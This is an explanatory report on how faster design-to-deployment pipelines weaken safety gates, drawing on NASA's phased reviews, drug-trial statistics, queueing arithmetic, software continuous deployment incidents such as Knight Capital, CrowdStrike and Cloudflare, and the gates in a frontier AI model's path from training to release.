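# Which safety checkpoints disappear when design-to-deployment pipelines compress

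## What a safety gate does and how a faster pipeline can weaken it

A safety gate is a point in a product's development where work stops until the product passes a stated test or a named person decides that work may continue. A crash test before a car goes on sale is a gate, and so is a drug regulator's ruling on a new medicine. A pipeline is the whole path from design to use, including the gates. Pipeline compression is a large cut in the time that path takes, and it has happened in several fields. Software firms release in a day what once waited for months, regulators approve some drugs on early evidence, and in self-driving laboratories software picks the next experiment and robots run it. Developers of AI models are shortening their pipelines too. Part of the time saved comes from doing the same steps faster, and part from overlapping or dropping steps.

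An escape is a fault that passes a gate and appears later. Exposure is how much a product is used, measured in patients, machines or model runs, before somebody finds the fault and stops it. An escape that is a nuisance at low exposure can be a disaster at high exposure.

### The stage-gate idea

Management writers call the general pattern stage-gate, a term that first appeared in print in 1988. *The Stage-Gate Model*, by Robert Cooper, who coined the term, describes a project as a series of stages, each preceded by a gate where senior managers decide whether to continue the project, kill it, hold it or send it back. The team brings results of a kind agreed in advance, the managers judge them against set criteria, and a decision to continue releases money and staff for the next stage. The practice is older than the term. In the early 1960s, NASA often moved almost directly from feasibility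 studies to approving full-scale hardware. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* says that a directive of October 1965 divided each project into four phases (advanced studies, definition, design, and development with operations) and gave management at least one more point at which to intervene. The US Air Force had a similar scheme.

These early gates protected budgets more than lives. On four NASA spacecraft programs begun in 1959 and 1960, costs grew to four or five times the first estimate, mainly because nobody had a well-defined design at the start. On three satellite projects that already had a design, costs came to 1.1 to 1.3 times the estimate. The comparison is rough, since two of those three were also among NASA's cheapest projects. A safety gate has the same form, but its criterion is whether the product is safe enough for the next step rather than whether the project is worth more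 funding.

### Five things one gate can supply

A gate's most visible effect is to produce evidence, because people run tests before it that they might otherwise skip. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether licensing in the style of the US Food and Drug Administration would suit AI. It points out that a regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the cost of such licensing comes from those experiments, and little of it from the ruling.

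The amount of evidence a safety gate needs depends on how rare the feared fault is. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician, gives the example of a developer that wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded teams could get a dangerous ability out of its model. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a single success, even if the attempts were independent and resembled the real threat. According to the essay, a team of three to ten experts usually does the testing.

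Elapsed time matters separately because some faults take a while to appear, however carefully anyone looks. A seal may leak only after a month of use. Time is also the easiest of the five to lose, since hardly anyone writes it down as a requirement. NASA's 1965 directive did not specify how much time might pass between phases. If a committee meets every six weeks, the product can run for up to six more weeks before each decision. Switching to daily meetings removes those weeks without anyone deciding they were unnecessary.

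A gate can also bring in reviewers who didn't work on the project. The people who did usually want it to go ahead, and they tend to share the assumptions that produced its faults. A later NASA document on program management therefore defines evaluation as independent work done "outside the advocacy chain" of the project, by people who are not involved in arguing for it.

None of this does much good unless somebody has the authority to stop the work. By 1967 James Webb, NASA's administrator, believed he had lost control of what he was approving, and the fire that killed three Apollo astronauts that January had shown how much was hidden in the organization. He had the approval system rebuilt around a new office under Harold Finger, who needed the power to refuse his signature. Finger saw the temptation to let the program offices do as they pleased and warned that "if you do that very often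 you completely confuse your system." Carpenter and Ezell similarly argue that drug regulators' power to dictate how firms test depends heavily on their power to withhold approval, because firms need the test results to get their drugs approved.

The last of the five is a record of what the testers found, who decided and why. Webb wanted a system in which "no one could bury a problem and keep it buried." A record lets investigators trace a problem that got through back to the decision that allowed it, and it makes people more embarrassed to sign a careless approval. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead as part of justifying a release.

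A gate can lose any of these five properties and keep its name. In a proper yearly roadworthiness test for cars, the mechanic measures the brakes on rollers, leaves the car standing long enough for a slow leak to show, did not do last month's repairs himself, can refuse the certificate, and writes down the readings. The car would still count as tested if the mechanic only pressed the brake pedal, had just ten minutes per car, was checking his own repair, could not stop the owner from ignoring a bad result, or issued a sticker without any figures, but each of these changes removes one of the five properties.

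*New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the Product Development and Management Association, describes a similar problem inside companies. Gates meant to improve decisions turned into rituals, and teams worked at passing them instead of building and testing solutions. The number of gates on a process chart is therefore a poor measure of how much checking happens.

### Six ways compression weakens a gate

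| Change to the gate | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The gate goes and nothing replaces it | A software team stops holding a sign-off meeting before each release |
| Merged | One decision takes the place of two | A manufacturer approves the prototype and the production line at one meeting |
| Shortened | Reviewers get less time for the same question | A safety review that had a month now has a week |
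| Automated | Software applies the test and lets the work through | A program replays old faults and ships the update if none returns |
| Postponed | The product goes into use first and the check comes later | A regulator approves a cancer drug because tumours shrink, and the company tests afterwards whether patients live longer |
| Bypassed | The gate stands, but somebody classes the change as a kind that need not pass it | A developer gives an AI model new tools and files this as a settings change |

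Real cases combine these changes. In an interview for Five is' *Stage-Gate*, Cooper says that even the stages overlap in accelerated projects, so the idea of a stage matters less. The decision once made between two stages then has no obvious place, and merging gates can end up removing them. Shortening and automation also often occur together. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, of the company's preparedness team, responded that automation had helped it strike "a good balance."

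An answer like Heidecke's is satisfactory for some of the five functions but not others. Automated tests can produce as much evidence in a day as people once produced in a month, and they leave a good record. But they don't give a slow fault more days to appear, and they don't provide a colleague who notices something that was not on the list. If a check is postponed, the evidence may still arrive, and may even be better, but it arrives after exposure has begun, when stopping means taking a product away from people who already depend on it. A bypass can remove all five functions for the change in question, and it is the hardest to notice afterwards because the gate's own records show nothing wrong.

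Still, some of these changes make a pipeline safer. Before Webb's reforms, a NASA proposal might collect 25 or 30 concurrences, which sometimes took a year, and with that many signatures it is hard to say who has approved anything. Webb merged them into one signature that somebody had to answer for. Part of the gain was not realized in practice, because line officials afterwards failed to understand or use phased planning. Removing a gate that has become a ritual doesn't make a pipeline less safe, and it frees reviewers for a gate that works. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper himself criticized stage-gate systems as too slow and bureaucratic and proposed "fuzzy" gates, where approval could be conditional and depend on the situation. Conditional approval is a mild form of postponed gate, and it is reasonable if somebody checks that the team meets the condition.

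The case for automating a safety gate is perhaps strongest when the gate checks for faults that have happened before. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that act through software tools, recommends replaying known failures as the first test before any release. It describes this as particularly effective against accidental faults caused by editing a system's instructions, memory or tool connections without retraining the model. A human committee would probably never see such small changes, so the automated test covers changes that would otherwise skip review. It catches only old faults that return, so the survey follows it with simulation, sandboxed trials and live monitoring to catch others.

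Gates do not necessarily slow a pipeline. Cooper cites a benchmarking study in which companies using stage-gate reported shorter development times, often by 30%. That figure may be too high, because he holds the trademark on the method and the companies were reporting their own results. But rejecting bad projects early saves time, and a speed-up alone does not show that a check has been dropped.

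### How a frontier AI model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides such a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A finer division has six steps, each of which could have a gate.

The pipeline begins with the training run, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers. The first adjustments train it to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the adjustments favour whatever scored well. The training gate, a recent idea, is the decision to start such a run or let it continue. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* held that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would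 form a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

During a training run, the developer saves versions of the model. Engineers usually call these checkpoints, but this report calls them snapshots to avoid confusion with safety checks. The snapshot gate is a test of one snapshot, and the result decides whether training continues. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new governing institutions, favours evaluations during training as well as after it, because they can reveal a threat earlier.

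The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model before its public release, or without one. The internal-use gate is the decision to allow this. It is less settled than the gates around public release, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* relays a suggestion that developers borrow oversight methods for it from nuclear research and medical devices. But a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" capability threshold above which the company requires safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold for cybersecurity.

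Pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before the public gets access. The gate is the comparison of the results with limits set beforehand. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the lower, "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert advice, and experience with models already in use as evidence alongside test scores.

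The next step is the release gate, where someone decides whether to release the model, in what form and under what conditions. The developer usually publishes a system card with the decision, which reports the tests and safeguards. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, the top leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisers supply expertise but cannot stop a release on their own, and they probably do not stand outside the advocacy chain in NASA's sense. For drugs, a public agency holds the veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could eventually hold a similar power over high-risk models.

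After release, a developer may train the model further, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. The update gate is the decision about whether such a change needs fresh tests before it reaches users. A careful developer sends the change to a small share of users first (a canary release) and keeps the previous version ready for a rollback. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Revising a report does not by itself hold back an update.

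The drug comparison is weakest at this last step. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* explains that a change to an approved drug requires new studies to show that the old evidence still applies. Carpenter and Ezell list an identifiable product as one of the conditions that make approval regulation workable. A drug meets this condition because its molecule identifies it. An AI model that its developer keeps changing may not meet it, and someone has to judge after each change whether it is still the model that passed.

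## Why review is squeezed when the work around it speeds up

A safety gate can lose time even when nobody wants less safety, just because the work before it gets faster while the gate stays the same. Four short calculations show how, two about delay and two about the faults that review is meant to catch.

### Review as a share of the cycle

If a team builds for B weeks and then waits R weeks for review, review takes up R/(B + R) of the cycle. With 40 weeks of building and 4 of review, that is 4/44, or 9%. If better tools cut the building to 4 weeks, the same review takes up 4/8, or 50%. The reviewers are working as before, but a manager looking for the biggest delay now finds it in review.

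Cutting the review also saves a larger share of the cycle than it used to. Halving it to 2 weeks would have shortened the old cycle by less than 5%, hardly enough to justify a dispute with the safety staff, but it shortens the new cycle by 25%. Speeding up building further achieves little by comparison, since the cycle would last 4 weeks even if building took no time. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law: the time the other parts of a job take limits the gain from speeding up one part.

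Speeding up the other work doesn't force a team to cut review. A team that has gone from 44 weeks to 8 could double its four-week review and still finish in 12. But a team in a race soon compares its schedule with a rival's 8 weeks instead of its own earlier 44.

### Queues in front of the reviewers

Faster builders also send reviewers more work. Let a be the number of projects reviewers receive in an average week, and m the number they could finish in a week if never idle. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a project's arrival to the decision is 1/(m − a) weeks.

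In the model, projects arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. One reviewer or committee reviews them one at a time, in order of arrival. Review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/m weeks, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. No project drops out, and the queue has run long enough that its average length no longer changes.

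The formula follows in two steps. Over a long period, the number of projects in the system must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back. So a times the share of time with n projects equals m times the share of time with n + 1. Each further project is therefore less likely by a factor of a/m, and the average number present works out at a/(m − a). That number must also equal a times the average stay, because a projects arrive each week and each remains for that long. Dividing by a gives 1/(m − a). With m = 10:

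| Arrivals per week | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of projects in the system | Reviewers' idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 | 20% |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 | 5% |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 | 1% |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 projects a week, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. The idle time at 8, which can look like waste, absorbs weeks when many projects happen to arrive together. At 10 the queue never stabilizes, and at 12 it grows by two projects every week.

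Waits in real queues are often shorter. If every review took the same time, the wait before a review began would be half as long, and builders may hold work back when they see a long line. But if they don't hold work back and arrivals stay irregular, waits still rise steeply near full capacity.

Few organizations let a queue grow for long, and the easiest remedy is to spend less time on each project. Suppose arrivals double from 8 to 16 projects a week and management insists on keeping the old half-week turnaround. The reviewers must then be able to finish 18 projects a week. If nobody hires more reviewers, the average review in a 40-hour week has to shrink from 4 hours to about 2.2. A fixed deadline, like those that drug regulators work under, has the same effect when applications multiply and staff numbers do not. Reviews get shorter, but no document records a decision to check less.

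### How many trials it takes to see a fault

Whether a shorter review catches a fault depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault appears in a share p of uses, n independent trials will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the number of trials needed is n ≈ 3/p.

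The same calculation can be reversed to show that after n trials without a fault, one can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is better for small tests. By that formula, ten trials without a fault are compatible with a fault in one use out of four.

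If a side effect strikes 1 patient in 10,000, the chance of even one case in a trial of 3,000 patients is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or 26%, so about three such trials in four would miss it. A company would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of at least one case. These numbers are realistic. According to the FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a typical application describes 1,000 to 3,000 subjects. Most drugs that left the market because of liver damage had caused death or a transplant in at most 1 patient in 10,000.

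Cutting the trial to 1,500 patients lowers the chance of seeing the rare side effect from 26% to 14%, but a side effect that occurs in 1 patient out of 100 is still almost certain to appear. As a test is shortened, it first becomes worse at catching rare faults. It still catches common faults as well as before, so the people who shortened it see no sign that anything has gone wrong.

The figure of 3/p is a minimum, because somebody also has to recognize the fault. Severe liver injury rarely occurs spontaneously, so a single case stands out. Sudden deaths among heart patients are common enough that researchers need a control group to detect an increase, as the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) explains. For any study that finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients and for how long.

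Testers can sometimes detect a rare harm without a larger trial by looking for a more common warning sign. For liver damage, the sign is a combination of two blood results. Enzymes that leak from injured liver cells are elevated, and bilirubin, a pigment the liver normally clears, is above twice the normal limit with no other explanation. This combination is roughly ten times as common as the fatal injury. If the injury strikes 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance of showing the sign at least once. Trials of the heart drug dilevalol produced two such cases in about 1,000 people. The drug was never approved in the United States, and a study in Portugal after it went on sale found fatal liver injuries. This shortcut exists only because doctors already understood how the injury develops, so it isn't available for a new kind of fault, when nobody knows which sign to look for.

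### Computing time and calendar time

The detection formula doesn't require trials to run one after another, so a software developer who needs 30,000 can rent more computers and run them overnight. This works for any fault that appears within a single run, such as a crash on an odd input or an AI model's dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. The runs must resemble real use and be independent, since 30,000 near-copies of one test may reveal little more than one test would.

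Other faults take calendar time to appear. A nine-week test can't find a fault that takes at least ten weeks to develop, however many copies run side by side. For long-term medicines that treat non-life-threatening conditions, the FDA generally recommends testing on 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. It wants the full year because some serious side effects may begin only after more than six months. Treating 1,200 people for one month each would also provide 100 patient-years of data, and would reveal more about early side effects, but it couldn't detect those that take more than six months to begin.

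The long test's weakness is its small sample of 100 patients. If none of them has a particular adverse event in a year, the rule of three shows only that the event's yearly incidence is probably no greater than 3%. The ICH, the international body that harmonizes drug-testing standards, gives the same figure. A test needs both enough patients and enough time, because extra of one does not make up for too little of the other.

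Engineers can sometimes speed up a slow test by heating a component to age it faster or running software against a simulated clock. But they have to understand the slow process well enough to imitate it, and usually someone has to have watched it happen at normal speed first. The search for ways to misuse an AI model can probably be sped up only in part. Automated attackers can try thousands of approaches in an hour, but human users take weeks to share tricks and build on them.

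Compressing a pipeline can leave less time for faults to appear, even if the review itself doesn't change. In the 44-week cycle, early versions may have sat on people's desks for months before review, long enough for someone to notice, by accident, a fault that takes ten weeks to appear. The 8-week cycle ends before that fault would appear.

### Harm before a stop

A fault that escapes review does harm until somebody notices it and stops it. If a product is used u times an hour and a share p of those uses fail, there will be about p × u × T failures before the stop, where T is the number of hours it takes to detect the fault and halt the product.

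Say a service handles a million requests an hour and one in 10,000 fails, or 100 an hour. If the operators take a day to stop the fault, it causes 2,400 failures. If they take ten minutes, it causes about 17. To get the same improvement from testing, they would have to lower the fault rate to one in 1.44 million, and confirming that rate would take over 4 million trials without a failure. This is the basic argument for replacing long review with fast rollback, and it is a good one for faults that show quickly and do limited damage.

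T has two parts, though, the time to notice a problem and the time to halt the release, and a canary release affects them differently. Suppose the operators notice a problem only after 20 failures and then need an hour to halt. At full release, with 100 failures an hour, they notice after 12 minutes, and another 100 failures occur before the halt, for a total of 120. With a canary release to 1% of users, failures come at one an hour. The operators notice after 20 hours, and one more failure occurs before the halt, for a total of 21. The canary release prevents most of the harm but requires 20 hours of waiting. A team in a hurry that widened the release after two hours would probably have seen only two failures and dismissed them.

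The formula assumes that harm ends when use ends, but harm from slow faults continues afterward. Suppose 20,000 new patients start a drug each month, and it injures 1 in 10,000 of them six months later. By the time the first case appears, 120,000 people have started the drug. About 12 of them will fall ill even if sales stop that day, assuming it is too late to prevent the injury by stopping treatment. A quick halt after the first failure is also too late when a single failure would be catastrophic.

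### Evidence from science

Scientific research is a fair test of the queueing argument, because AI has made it much quicker to propose ideas than to test them. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, that finished in hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a microbiologist whose team had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Co-Scientist, which had no access to the unpublished result, ranked the same explanation first within two days, but it had not done the laboratory work that confirmed the explanation.

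*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect across whole fields, using a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, and an inventory of over 2,600 specialized AI models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and about 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

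This is roughly what the model predicts when a rises and m does not. The differences between fields also fit the model. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

The survey offers moderate support. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The backlog figures are respondents' impressions of their own work. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, so part of the longer queue may be ideas not worth testing. A laboratory can also let its queue grow, because an untested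 hypothesis does no harm while it waits. A company with customers waiting has a reason to cut the review instead, and the survey did not measure that kind of pressure.

Smaller checks have grown as well. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often after requests that needed greater expertise. They may have checked many of the other answers without typing anything, so the unchecked share is unknown.

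### Faster tools for reviewers

Both delay calculations hold reviewers' speed fixed, but critics of the squeeze argument can fairly object that reviewers have AI tools too. By the queueing formula, if arrivals double from 8 to 16, raising capacity from 10 to 18 keeps the delay at half a week. Reviewers therefore need to become only 80% faster. If their speed also doubles, the delay falls to a quarter of a week. On this view, the squeeze lasts only until reviewers catch up.

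Mathematics is the field best suited to automated review. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step. Yet Thang Luong, who led the work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing system Aletheia, still expects "proof indigestion", as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. He proposes more automated verification. This can check whether a proof is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians cared about.

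The case is weaker in drug development. McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops* credits AI with cutting late-stage development by as much as 12 months, but McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so the figure deserves some caution. The paper presents the sequence of stage gates as an obstacle to further gains and proposes a "virtual review", in which AI compares a draft application with the regulator's past feedback and flags gaps before the company files. This could well spare regulators a lot of defective paperwork. It could also teach companies what satisfies a reviewer without making any drug safer, and if it lets them file more often, the regulator's queue will grow.

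The objection will probably hold for more kinds of evidence each year, but not for the part of review that consists of waiting. Cells need time to grow, and as Google DeepMind concedes, "even automation cannot rush nature's clock." Suppose a four-week review consists of three weeks of tests and one week of running the product while people watch for faults that take time to appear. If automation cuts the tests to a day, the week of watching goes from a quarter of the review to more than 80% of it. That week then becomes the obvious thing to cut, and it is hard to defend because nothing happens for most of it.

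## Continuous deployment in software

In continuous deployment, every change that passes its checks goes into use immediately, and a firm may release many changes a day. Many software firms now watch a product in use, starting with a small share of users, instead of watching the finished product for a week before release.

### The old gates and their replacements

Under the older method, a firm gathered months of changes into one release. A code freeze stopped developers from adding further changes, and a separate team tested the frozen version, often for weeks. A change approval board of managers and specialists from outside the project then decided whether the release could go ahead. Operations staff installed approved releases on a scheduled date, usually at a quiet hour.

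Now a developer submits each change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on before it joins the main program. Automated tests run on it within minutes. The change then goes to a canary group, and operators widen the release or roll it back depending on what their monitoring shows. Many teams also put new functions behind feature flags, switches that turn them on or off without a new installation.

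| Old gate | What replaced it | What survived | What became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code freeze | Automated tests on every change | A known version to test | Quiet days in which a slow fault could show |
| Separate testing phase | Automated tests, then a canary release | Evidence, usually more of it | Testers who did not write the code and who notice things not on the list |
| Change approval board | Review by a colleague, sometimes automatic approval | A second person who can refuse, and a record | Distance from the project, and a view across teams |
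| Scheduled release | Staged rollout, feature flags, rollback | The power to stop, which now lasts through the whole release | A date for which everyone affected can prepare |

Records have probably improved. A board's minutes might note only that it approved a release, while a development platform logs who wrote each change, who reviewed it and which tests it passed. But reviewers have become less independent. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, recommends peer review as the way to meet a common regulatory rule that nobody may approve their own change. Approval by a teammate satisfies the rule, but the teammate is still inside what NASA called the advocacy chain.

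### A staged rollout in numbers

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, and its current version fails on one request in 1,000. The new version has a fault that raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. The team releases it to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, spending an hour at each stage. The team halts the release if failures exceed the number expected at the current version's rate by more than three standard deviations. For random failures, the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected number.

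| Share of users | Requests in the hour | Failures expected if sound | Halt above | Failures expected with the fault | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 19 | 15 | 12% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 130 | 150 | 95% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 500 | 567 | 750 | Over 99.9% |

The first stage usually misses this fault, because 15 failures are not unusual when 10 are normal. The second stage usually catches it, after about 55 extra failures, compared with 500 if the team had released the version to everyone and checked after an hour. The first stage is meant to catch severe faults, such as a version that fails on one request in 50, which would exceed the limit after about six minutes and 20 failed requests.

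A lower limit would catch the fault earlier but would also stop more sound releases. Teams often compare the canary group with an equal group still on the old version, because failure rates change with the time of day.

A canary release reveals only what the team measures. If a shop's website loads quickly but shows the wrong price, the monitoring software may count the request as a success. A three-hour canary release won't reveal a fault in the monthly billing run, whatever share of users it covers. Rollback works only if the old version can read the data the new one has stored, and rolling back can't recall a sent email or cancel a completed trade.

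The stages are longer for software that runs on customers' own machines. CrowdStrike, a security company, tests new versions of its program automatically, runs them internally, and passes them to early adopters before offering them to all customers. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind, so that some of their machines run only versions that others have already tried.

### Evidence on approval boards

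DORA surveys software professionals and relates their working methods to four measures of performance: how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. Its 2019 research linked formal external approval to slower delivery and found no evidence that it was linked to a lower failure rate. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, had reported the same pattern, calling outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" in a passage that Vinta Software quotes.

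That verdict goes further than the data. If boards slow delivery and leave the failure rate unchanged, they are worse only in speed, though almost every software firm values speed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* repeats the finding that organizations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. But DORA counts slow delivery as part of low performance, so a board that only caused delay would help to produce that result.

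The finding on failure rates matters more for safety, but it has three weaknesses. Respondents report their own practices and results. Firms with fragile or critical systems may be more likely to set up boards, which could hide a real benefit. A failure rate also counts a five-minute glitch and a ruinous outage as one failure each, so it would barely change if a board prevented one disaster in ten years.

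The UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied financial firms' own records of over a million technology changes made in 2019. About 1.6% caused an incident. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), the boards that review changes approved over 90% of the major ones the regulator looked at, and some boards had not rejected any. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) adds that the regulator suggested these boards may work more like flight control, coordinating changes rather than checking their safety.

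A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, since teams may prepare better when they expect questions. But Regulation Tomorrow reports that the regulator also found higher success rates at firms with smaller, more frequent releases than at firms with long release cycles. This supports DORA with better data, though not conclusively, because firms with less outdated technology also had fewer failures and presumably find frequent release easier.

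Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents, so the study does not support dropping oversight altogether. The study also found that emergency changes, which often skip the usual assurance, were less likely to fail than normal ones. The regulator was unsure why, but suggested that people may be more alert in an emergency.

Some large firms have automated the approval itself. *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022), a talk, describes how Morgan Stanley used data from development work to assess the risk of each change and approve changes automatically. Paul reported better delivery and lower risk. He is an executive at the bank and so not a neutral source, but his account shows that a heavily regulated firm could adopt the method.

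All this is fairly good evidence that a firm can remove the board for ordinary changes without more of them failing, if the replacements work. It is much weaker evidence about rare, very large failures.

### Why small, reversible changes matter

If each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, a team that releases 100 changes separately should expect one bad release, and it will know which change caused it. If the team instead combines all 100 into one release, that release has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one fault.

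Releasing 100 changes in one batch causes the same number of faults on average as releasing them one at a time, but each fault is harder to deal with. Somebody has to find the faulty change among the 100, which takes up to seven rounds of testing if each round halves the list. The changes also form 4,950 pairs, any of which might conflict. Rolling back the release withdraws 99 good changes along with the bad one, so managers will hesitate to do it.

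Approval boards can add to the risk they are meant to control. When approval takes weeks, teams save up changes and submit them together. DORA found support for this in its data and warns of a vicious cycle in which a firm responds to an outage by requiring more approvals, batches grow, and the next outage is worse.

The argument depends on changes having small effects, but even a one-character change to a setting can shut down a whole network. It also depends on teams being able to notice harm in time and reverse it.

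### Changes that skipped the gates

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, traces the loss to a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter made Power Peg stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, since it no longer used the function.

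In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders with the flag arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades.

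Knight Capital nominally had a staged rollout, monitoring and a rollback. But the exchange's programme started only on August 1, so the earlier stages probably put no live orders through the new code. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which no automatic control enforced. The rollback removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, so the flag activated the old Power Peg code there too.

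Knight did not retest the code after moving the counter, or have a second person check the copying of files to a server. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and deployment, order limits and incident response. After leftover test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight had mainly fixed the system involved, a response the SEC criticized as too narrow.

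CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon sensor, a program that protects computers against attack, in stages, but did not do the same for Rapid Response Content, frequent updates that help the sensor recognize new threats. CrowdStrike described this content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024). On July 19, 2024, one such update caused the sensor to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows computers around the world crashed.

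TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike deployed the update based on tests in March, an automatic content validator, and the success of earlier updates. The validator had a bug. The March tests took place before that type of content was first used, so they couldn't cover the update that failed in July. By the rule of three, past successes are weak evidence unless there are very many of them.

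The fast path had a safety purpose, because a security company that takes days to respond to a new attack leaves its customers exposed. But releasing the update to a small group of machines an hour before the rest would have reduced protection only slightly and would probably have revealed the crash. Rollback was a poor substitute, since a computer has to be running to receive a correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash.

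Afterwards, CrowdStrike gave content updates many of the safeguards it already had for code. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists automated tests for all existing types of content, along with more deployment layers and acceptance checks.

**Cloudflare, 2025.** Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites. On November 18, 2025, a permissions change made one of its databases write duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network. The software on those machines failed because the file exceeded its size limit, according to the post-mortem by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, which Willison (2025) quotes. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on December 5.

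The November incident began with a change to database access, not a new release of the traffic software. Cloudflare's systems then produced the file that caused the failure as part of their routine operation, so there was no obvious moment for a reviewer to step in. A gate could still have worked if Cloudflare had sent each new file to a few machines first, or if the software had rejected the oversized file and kept using the last good one.

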